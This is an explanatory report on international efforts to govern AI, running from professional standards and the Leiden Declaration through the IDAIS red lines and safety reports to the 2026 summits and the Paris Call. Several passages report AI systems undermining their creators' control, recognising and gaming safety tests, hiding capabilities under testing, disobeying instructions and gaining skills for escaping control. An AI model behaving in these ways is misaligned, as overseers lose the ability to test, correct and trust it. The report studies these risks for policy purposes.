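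The institute also writes technical standards, including the one behind Wi-Fi, and has used this experience to turn ethical aims into engineering procedures. Under IEEE 7000, published in 2021, a team describes how people will use a planned system, asks those affected which of their values it might help or harm, ranks the values, and converts them into requirements that engineers can design for and test. For example, a team building a hospital scheduling tool might turn patients' privacy into a requirement that the software delete records after 30 days.

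Another 2021 standard, IEEE 7001, grades the transparency of autonomous systems from 0 to 5, with separate scales for users, accident investigators and other groups. A hospital could require a particular grade in its contract with a supplier. These grades resemble the 1975 containment levels more than anything in the ACM code does, because an outsider can check whether a product meets them. But the standard does not specify which grade a given system needs, so others have to decide. Both standards are voluntary unless a customer or a government requires them.

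### What machine learning conferences require

Conferences have more direct influence over AI researchers, many of whom need accepted papers to get jobs and promotions. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including its ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. Reviewers could refer worrying papers to colleagues with ethics expertise.

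The organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist the next year. By 2025 they were rejecting without review any paper that lacked the checklist. Authors had to answer questions about matters such as the limits of their results, possible harms to society, and safeguards for any released model or data with a high risk of misuse. They could answer "no" if they explained why, and a "no" was not by itself grounds for rejection. ICML, another leading conference, has required an impact statement since 2024, but it supplies a stock sentence for authors who see no consequences worth highlighting.

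Conference rules make researchers disclose more than they otherwise would, but conference reviewers see a paper only after the researchers have trained the model. The National Institutes of Health, by contrast, examined a biologist's safety plans before paying for the experiment. A company can also avoid the conference rules by announcing its model on its own website.

### The Leiden Declaration

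Mathematicians face the same difficulty, as AI companies announce mathematical results in blog posts and press releases. In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists from ten countries met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, the Netherlands, to discuss the mechanisation of mathematics. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology convened a group of 16 researchers involved in the project, from 15 universities according to Universiteit Leiden (2026). They spent the next eight months writing a declaration and revising it in response to comments from other mathematicians. All 16 listed university affiliations and none listed a company, although some participants in the Leiden meeting had experience in industry.

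The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026, warns that AI could flood reviewers with plausible but faulty proofs, obscure whose ideas a result depends on, and let companies decide which problems mathematicians work on. It also raises concerns about the use of AI in warfare and mass surveillance. Its main concern is the health of mathematics as a discipline, whereas the biologists of 1975 were trying to protect laboratory workers and the public from an accident.

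The declaration contains eleven recommendations for individual mathematicians, eight for mathematical organisations and research funders, and four for policymakers. It also makes a more general appeal to companies.

- **Mathematicians** should disclose their use of AI tools in a separate section of each paper, take full responsibility for its correctness, and refuse to credit an AI system as an author. They should also weigh the ethical consequences of their research and withdraw from harmful work "if necessary".
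- **Organisations and funders** should insist on peer-reviewed publication, keep authors' work out of training data unless the authors consent, and support laboratories that are independent of industry.
- **Policymakers** should regulate the AI industry, strengthen authors' legal protections, pay for public computing facilities, and consult experts instead of relying on companies' publicity.
- **Companies** that work with mathematicians should meet the same standards and let employees speak openly about company policy.

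Under the declaration, a mathematician whose AI system finds a proof of a lemma (a minor result needed for a larger one) must say that she used the system, check the proof herself and look for earlier work that the system may have drawn on without citing it. If she can't establish whose idea it was, she should say so in the paper. A journal could require all this now. The provisions on companies are much harder to apply, and the declaration concedes that mathematicians have "no comparable role in the corporate decision-making" that increasingly affects their field.

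Two of the recommendations are in tension. The drafters want mathematicians to practise open science, which makes research available to everyone, but they also want authors to control whether AI developers train on their work. A paper that anyone can download is easy to train on, whatever its author prefers. The drafters propose better licences and stronger legal protection, which only legislatures and courts can enforce.

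The declaration does not halt any research. The closest it comes to a moratorium is suggesting that mathematicians decide for themselves whether protecting their values is worth delaying results. The text describes AI as of May 2026. Because AI systems have become far better at mathematics since then, its advice to discount companies' claims is now more outdated than its rules on disclosure and credit.

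### How mathematicians and the press received it

More than 2,600 people have signed the declaration, including Peter Scholze, who holds the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and the Edinburgh Mathematical Society welcomed it as "timely and important", a weaker commitment than endorsement. The number and standing of the signatories make the declaration good evidence of mathematicians' concerns, but it is not good evidence of their practice because nobody checks whether signatories disclose their use of AI.

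Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, described the declaration as proposed rules to stop AI from overpowering humans in mathematics. The Next Web reported in its headline that mathematicians were telling AI companies to stop using their work without permission. The headline was accurate about one demand but gave a lopsided picture of the declaration, which is addressed mostly to mathematicians.

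The drafters encouraged other professional organisations to endorse the declaration and add provisions suited to their own fields. Protein designers had adopted a set of commitments two years earlier. The Leiden declaration's influence has been most visible in mathematics. AIM's *AI4Math Workshop* (2026), an invitation to a meeting in Amsterdam on 4 December, lists it among the discussions that Dutch mathematicians would build on to write a shared vision for their field.

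The same invitation lists a second declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which 25 Fields medallists signed on 11 September. Tao, who signed it, invited others to do the same, as the Leiden group had, and linked to an Economist article about top mathematicians' outrage at OpenAI's methods (Tao 2026). The first declaration had probably not changed the companies' behaviour much if some of the field's most eminent people felt they had to protest again three months later.

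### The cap on arXiv submissions

Institutions that control publication can enforce rules as well as appeal to researchers' consciences. The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers, often before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators to screen submissions. Since 1 October 2026, it has limited each person to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at once.

Boboris (2026) explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that people could once write papers only so fast in practice, and that moderators restrained only the few who went far beyond that limit. AI has removed the limit. Monthly arXiv submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they produced almost 9,000 support requests. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were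 submitting many poor papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks.

The server had already tightened its rules several times. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated work. The cap of two submissions a month per researcher applies without the hearing and finding of misconduct that a complaint to ACM requires.

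Even so, Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4% more than in September. One reason, which the blogger telescoper (2026) had foreseen, is that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors, so members of a large group can take turns. Total submissions can also rise because more people submit one or two papers each. The cap may still have achieved its narrower aim of sharing the moderators' time more fairly, which the total does not measure.

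Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now lets its volunteers' time determine how much science enters the record each month. Someone who uses AI and laboratory automation well may produce more than two good papers a month, and even rejected submissions count towards the limit. This is a real drawback, because the cap restricts quantity without regard to quality. But a server that accepts more papers than anyone can screen also slows down good research. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. That is a reasonable defence if arXiv does revise the cap.

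### People who need no licence or membership

None of these institutions can stop a person from building a frontier AI model. An AI researcher expelled from ACM can still train models, whereas a doctor who loses her licence has to stop treating patients. Many developers would not notice the loss of ACM membership. In the experiment by McNamara and colleagues, 88 of the 168 participants, all software engineering students or professional developers, had not been familiar with ACM beforehand. Control over publication has some influence on academics, who need papers for their careers, but much less on a company that earns its money from customers and can describe its models wherever it likes.

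This is a convincing argument against relying on professional codes to restrain frontier AI companies, but a less convincing one against having codes at all. An engineer who refuses to release an unsafe system is in a stronger position if she can point to a duty that her profession recognises, and a company that depends on scarce experts has some reason to listen. A professional society can also write rules that a more powerful body later enforces, as the National Institutes of Health did with the biologists' rules in 1976.

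Governments could instead require AI developers to hold licences, but licensing individuals would fit the industry poorly. In medicine, the licensed doctor usually makes the decision that puts a patient at risk. At an AI company, executives decide when to release a model that hundreds of people have built, and if a licensed engineer refused to take part, they could replace that engineer with another licence holder. A permit that the company could lose would put the penalty closer to those executives.

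## International dialogues and joint reports by scientists

Over four days at Asilomar in 1975, biologists assessed the risk of different types of experiment, agreed on rules for them, and accepted those rules for their own laboratories. Scientists have taken up parts of this work for AI through four international initiatives: the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the Singapore Consensus, the International AI Safety Report and a scientific panel at the United Nations. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 and 2025 calls for restraint, has a leading role in all four.

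### Five meetings of Chinese and Western scientists

Bengio started the Dialogues in October 2023 with Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. According to the Dialogues' own website, the first meeting was held at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley. The participants agreed that countries had to coordinate their research and regulation to prevent unacceptable risks to humanity from uncontrolled AI development.

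In Beijing in March 2024 they became much more specific. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five limits. In outline, no AI system should:

1. be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
2. act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
3. substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons;
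4. be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
5. be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

These red lines are closer to the rules of 1975 than the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 were. Three of them concern what a system is able to do, so a developer would have to test for the ability rather than wait to see whether the system used it. But "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" still need definitions. The line on self-improvement is also hard to apply to a company that uses AI to build AI. The company stays within the limit if an agent suggests a change to its successor's training and an engineer studies the change before making it, but crosses the limit if the agent trains the successor without approval. It is less clear whether the company has crossed the limit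 if an engineer approves hundreds of such changes a day without reading them.

The signatories also explained how governments could enforce the red lines. Each government would register AI models and training runs above a certain size or ability. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line, and an international audit would check each country's regulations against a global standard. A country that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. That threat would put pressure on companies that sell abroad, but not on military laboratories or developers that give their models away.

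The scientists worked further on enforcement in Venice in September 2024, and Gardels reprints their recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They wanted an international body to bring national safety authorities together, and independent funds for safety research that would eventually equal a third of all spending on AI research and development. They also proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, while developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that the chance of harm is low. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it, a review similar to the one biologists seeking grants faced in 1976.

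Futurism found the Venice statement relatively vague about the risks and how they might arise. The next two statements were more concrete. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants focused on deception and warned that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They called for mandatory safety testing, internationally verified red lines, and research on systems that are safe by design. The first two requests largely repeated those made in Beijing and Venice, which suggests that governments had not met them.

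The London meeting, held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt mainly with people who use AI to do harm. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the statement in Chinese and English. The signatories predicted that within a year, criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors with minimal resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states. They thought some damage was already likely. On biology, they reported that in two years the leading systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. By mid-2025, AI could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work.

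The scientists asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber ability that would trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release. They wanted these thresholds in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access so that the defenders could fix vulnerabilities first. Anthropic had started doing something similar with Claude Mythos Preview ten days earlier, so the proposal was evidently practical. For biology, the scientists recommended graded oversight modelled on biosafety levels, mandatory DNA synthesis screening, and the removal of dangerous knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

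In London the scientists also wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Two years earlier, in Beijing, they had proposed that no system should be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Whether anyone had crossed that line depended on how much human direction the systems needed, but no authority was responsible for deciding.

### How the scientists write the statements, and who pays

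In Beijing and Venice, the scientists held the discussions that became the basis of the statement on the first day and presented it to officials or other policymakers on the second. In London they drafted and signed the text over three days. The organisers describe discussion and signing but mention no votes, whereas the participants in 1975 voted. Someone who disagreed in Beijing could decline to sign, so one cannot tell from the signatures how much dissent there was. Silicon UK quotes one participant, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, as finding "remarkable agreement" about the red lines.

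The organisers list 25 signatories in Beijing and 33 in Venice, including a few of their own staff. Groups this small can write a precise text more easily than the 150 or so people at the 2017 conference could, but their agreement is less representative.

The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, runs the Dialogues. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) says it began in 2023 as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and has since become independent. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses* records two grants totalling $1,167,513, and the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $450,000 for the Dialogues in 2025 and 2026.

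### The research priorities agreed in Singapore

Employees of rival AI companies have found it easier to agree on what to research than on limits on AI. In April 2025 Singapore brought scientists together to decide which problems in AI safety most needed work. The resulting Singapore Consensus grouped these problems into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after their release. A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It added a fourth area, society's resilience to failures and misuse, because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough.

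More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed in a personal capacity, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The contributors describe the text as "not a policy document" and do not ask any company to stop or slow down. One priority is to develop safety tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested and hides what it can do. A company that shares such a test gives away little of commercial value, and its competitors' models become safer too. The contributors argue that this makes safety research a common interest, at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property.

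The 2026 edition has a companion report on AI agents, whose ten principles are closer to rules. Under "least privilege", for example, an agent should have only the permissions its task requires, so an agent that books flights would have no access to its user's medical records. The report describes good practice but does not bind anyone to it.

The contributors acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They write that better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them and are accountable if they do not. This is a significant concession in a research agenda, because more research cannot provide those incentives or that accountability.

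### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned a regular scientific assessment of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many different tasks). The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Over 100 experts contributed to the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and a team of just over 30 wrote it. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of the panel.

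The advisers could give only technical feedback, and the writers decided what to do with it. Governments have much more power over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summary for policymakers they approve line by line. The AI report's writers can therefore work faster and more frankly, but a minister can more easily dismiss a conclusion that her government never approved. The British government also helps produce the report, since its AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded.

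Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025. Their main findings were:

- AI was improving quickly but unevenly. Systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still made mistakes when counting the objects in a picture.
- Criminals and groups associated with states were using AI in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.
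- Several developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
- Safety tests had become less reliable, as models more often recognised a test or exploited loopholes in it.
- AI systems could not yet escape human control with no clear way back, but they were getting better at some of the skills this would take.
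- AI had not affected overall employment, although demand for early-career workers seemed to be falling in some occupations, such as writing.
- Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management was still voluntary.

Some of this soon went out of date. According to the report, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person half an hour. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An annual report will always have this problem, which is partly why the team published an interim update in October 2025.

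The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench a useless rule, while one that waits for proof may act too late. The biologists of 1975 chose early caution, whereas the report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio told Transformer that the slow progress in managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers" (Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*).

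For the second edition, the team narrowed its subject to risks that arise at the frontier of AI and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The team said other bodies would cover those subjects, including a new one at the United Nations. The change may still revive Blue and Hogan's complaint that talk of future disasters draws attention away from present harms.

### The United Nations panel

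The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They serve three years in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel released its first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July after three months of work, with one meeting in person and more than 60 online.

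The panel's main warning is that AI is advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern it. Its members found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that some already do not. They also wrote at length about inequality between countries. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Most governments lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

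The General Assembly confined the panel to civilian uses of AI, much as the 1975 meeting had excluded biological warfare. The panel could therefore describe the danger of criminals using AI to attack a power grid, but not of an army doing so.

Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, compares the UN's AI panel, which must report every year, with the IPCC, which takes six or seven years over each assessment. Governments could not agree on detailed procedures for the AI panel, so its members have to write their own rules on evidence, review and conflicts of interest. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, also notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names researchers from Google DeepMind and Microsoft among the appointees.

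A week after publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed the amounts they gave or its members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Publishing each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does, would let readers judge how much such links matter.

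Tucker and colleagues also thought the panel had smoothed over its disagreements, although its mandate was to document them. This is a fair criticism, because the members declare broad agreement and add that nobody has to endorse every detail, so a reader cannot tell which details they dispute. Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel had put catastrophic risks ahead of existing harms. That seems overstated, since most of the seven domains the panel covers concern matters such as health, jobs, human rights and child safety.

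Agreement between the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report also carries less weight than agreement between two unconnected groups would. Bengio leads both, several other experts are involved in both, and the panel cites the earlier report.

### Which of the three jobs these groups do

| Group | Assesses the risk | Agrees on rules | Commits those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar conference, 1975 | Yes, for types of experiment | Yes, with containment levels | Yes, at first without a penalty |
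| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Briefly, in its statements | Proposes rules for governments and companies | No |
| Singapore Consensus | Partly, to choose research priorities | No limits, but ten principles for AI agents | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes, in depth | No | No |
| UN scientific panel | Yes, across a wider range of subjects | No, its mandate excludes policy recommendations | No |

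Dividing the jobs has one advantage over the self-regulation of 1975, because people who assess AI without selling it have less reason to play down the risk and can leave the rules to governments that answer to voters. But this works only if someone does the remaining jobs. The scientists have produced two long assessments of AI risk in 2026 and several sets of proposed rules, but none of them binds developers.

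### Influence on governments and companies

There is little evidence that these efforts have changed policy. After the Beijing meeting, the organisers of the Dialogues reported that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. In Shanghai the scientists again met senior officials, as well as executives of Chinese technology companies. The organisers do not attribute any law or company decision to these meetings. The International AI Safety Report has official backing, yet at the Paris summit of February 2025 the summit's organisers relegated discussion of the first edition "to a back room", according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. It is too early to judge the UN panel, which presented its findings to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July and will inform the second in May 2027.

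Gardels hopes the Dialogues will follow the example of the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. He says Pugwash contributed to several arms treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which came six years after the first meeting. By that measure, the Dialogues, now three years old, could still contribute to a treaty. Gardels has an interest in their success because he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting.

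Even so, he says their main weakness is that the scientists who made the early discoveries in AI and now fear it most are seldom the people who build and sell it. Money and national rivalry, he writes, have given control to "the most ambitious and least cautious". He thinks only the moral authority of disinterested scientists might correct this.

A few signatories worked at AI companies. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice. But no head of a leading American AI company signed any of the first three statements, and Bowman could not commit Anthropic. Zhang probably could have committed Zhipu, but the statement he signed mainly calls for government regulation and contains no promise about Zhipu's next model.

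## AI summits held by governments

Limits on AI proposed by scientists become law only if governments enact them. Since November 2023 governments have discussed AI at a series of international summits, each in a different country. The first, at Bletchley Park in England, was about severe risks from the most capable models. By the fourth, in New Delhi, the emphasis had moved to access to AI and its use in economic development.

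| Summit | Text adopted | Who declined to sign | What outlived it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, by 28 countries and the European Union | None of the countries attending | The UK's AI Safety Institute and the International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, by ten countries and the EU, and a wider ministerial statement | China, which had attended the ministers' session | Companies' safety commitments and a network of government institutes |
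| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, by 58 countries | The United States and the UK | Current AI, a fund for AI in the public interest |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration, by more than 80 countries | Neither the United States nor China; both signed | Voluntary initiatives on access to AI |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government kept the first summit small. The countries present, which the UK government (2023) described as leading AI nations, included the United States and China. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI sent executives (Chambers, Technology Record). The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI models, and its signatories agreed to work together to prevent it. The text is about 1,300 words long, according to SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023).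 It did not limit what companies could build.

The deadline set by the UK summit seems to have achieved more than the summit's declaration. According to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website, the government used the months before the summit to encourage AI companies to publish their safety policies. It also launched the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to test models and do research. Three years later, the institute is still testing models and experts are still producing the International AI Safety Report, which was commissioned at the summit.

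South Korea and the UK co-hosted the next summit in Seoul, partly by video. Leaders adopted a declaration that put innovation and inclusion alongside safety. Ministers from a larger group of 27 countries and the EU went further and promised to develop proposals, by the following summit, for thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. These thresholds could have become the summ
series' closest equivalent to the containment levels of 1975. The companies also made safety commitments, and several governments agreed to link their safety institutes. The resulting network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

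### The change of subject in Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit, which France and India organised together, did not produce the thresholds. Fifty-eight countries signed a statement there that covers access to AI, human rights, linguistic diversity and gender equality. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* adds that signatories agreed to address the risks AI might pose to information integrity. In *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of university seminar slides, Knott points out that the statement contains nothing concrete about AI safety and does not mention the International AI Safety Report.

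Investment received much more attention. President Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion fund for Europe. Groups that wanted to discuss security threats or company safety frameworks hastily arranged their own meetings in hotels around the city. RUSI notes that speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction from the opening address onwards, but also said little about the harms AI was already causing.

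The US and UK governments refused to sign the Paris summit agreement for nearly opposite reasons. The UK said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. JD Vance, the US vice-president, warned delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back. A stronger text might have won over the UK, but it would have given the US more to object to. China, Japan and Australia signed (ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI*).

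A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed the declaration. It relied on voluntary initiatives, so neither country gave up much by signing. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027, and hosts have been announced through 2028.

### The case for the change, and the case against

Some of the best arguments for the wider agenda came from people who were in New Delhi to discuss safety. AI Safety Connect, a non-profit that holds meetings alongside each summit, brought together several ministers and officials. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises what they said. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said that small states cannot dictate rules for systems built elsewhere, but can learn to turn scientific findings into policy. She compared this with aviation, where regulators set the distance required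 between aircraft only after long testing and simulation.

Gobind Singh Deo, her Malaysian counterpart, warned that standards have no effect in a country without an agency to enforce them. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank wanted richer countries and companies to help poorer ones build safety into AI systems early, before using them widely.

On this view, capacity is part of safety, because a health ministry that can't test a translation model may learn of an error like the Tigrinya mistranslation about antibiotics only from its patients. Wider participation is also fairer, since AI will affect everyone and most of the world had no say at the Bletchley summit.

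The case against the change is that the summits were meant to address a danger no country could manage alone, and governments stopped discussing it while models were improving quickly. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said the Paris declaration "completely ignores" the consensus on risks from smarter-than-human AI that governments had reached at Bletchley. The criticism seems right about Paris. Poorer countries' needs are a good reason to discuss training, testing and access to computers, but they do not explain why France used a summit to announce investment in France. The organisers could also have invited more countries without leaving out frontier risks, which would affect those countries too.

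The criticism is weaker for New Delhi, where officials such as Deo and Kim were asking for the means to make safety rules work. But helping national regulators would not restrain a company training a dangerous model in another country, so even a successful programme would not answer the original question at Bletchley.

### The UN Global Dialogue of July 2026

The United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its members had agreed to start the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution analysis, calls it the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and civil society. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue. Plenary sessions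 covered four themes: the opportunities of AI, the gap between countries with and without it, safety, and human rights and oversight.

Six months of consultation before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This does not mean governments thought safety unimportant, since most of them run countries where nobody trains frontier models, and they can do more about their own shortage of experts than about how a laboratory in California behaves. The other groups' ranking may overstate public concern about safety, because people who volunteer a submission to the UN about AI may worry about it more than the public does.

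The difference still matters because governments make the decisions. If they set the next session's agenda by their own ranking, safety will come after capacity-building, even though most of the other groups consulted wanted the reverse.

The United States took part only at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty, while the EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a pledge on child safety and renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons.

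Experts discussed the meeting later that month at a forum co-hosted by Brookings, under rules that kept their names private. Several saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape the rules for AI, but others found its discussion abstract. They also noticed an imbalance between the mandates of the UN's scientific panel, which serves for three years, and the Dialogue, which has permission to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. One participant thought the UN would do best to coordinate existing bodies instead of writing new frameworks.

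### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

Severe risks became a central topic of diplomacy again after the AI incidents of the summer. On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace, with many of the roughly 50 participants joining by video. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Companies were among the signatories of the text agreed that day, whereas only governments and international bodies had signed the earlier declarations in the series.

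The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries as signatories: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The other signatories are four research and advocacy groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

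The official lists differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits Sakana AI. The Canadian government had said the text was still open to endorsements, which could explain the extra countries but not the missing company. The wording also varies, as the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the urgent priorities but the Canadian version does not.

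The signatories make three main promises. They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format so that people can compare them. They will comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, subject to independent evaluation. They will share warnings about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation.

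The most concrete promise in the Paris Call is that developers will have mechanisms that can stop a model "within their control", including during training and internal use. An evaluator could test whether such a mechanism works. If a signatory found an agent attacking another company's servers during an internal test, it would have to be able to stop the agent, but the Call doesn't specify how serious the attack must be before the company has to act. The promise also doesn't cover copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded, since those are no longer within the developer's control.

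Other passages are weaker than they first appear. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a company could decide that a test is inappropriate. They only "acknowledge" the danger that someone will remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Their promise to comply strictly with national standards is only as strong as those standards. The executive order on frontier models that President Trump signed in June 2026 expressly rules out mandatory licensing, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have less to comply with in the United States than the wording suggests.

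The Paris Call has no deadlines or penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the call lacked means of enforcement, and that the call sets no shared limits on risk. Two and a half years earlier, ministers in Seoul had promised to work on such limits. Governments and companies have now agreed twice that they need common ways to judge dangerous models, but they have not agreed on what would make a model too dangerous.

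The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. Google and Meta did not sign either, even though both had sent executives to meet the G7 leaders in France in June. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the November discussion, so the US government was willing to talk. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, which makes the text more than a declaration by countries without frontier laboratories. But a signatory could honour all of it and still face competitors that had not made the same commitments.

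### The call for a global framework within a year

Two weeks later, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, compared with three in 2017.

At the close of the summit on 23 November, Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted governments to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, so that they could learn from each other's mistakes.

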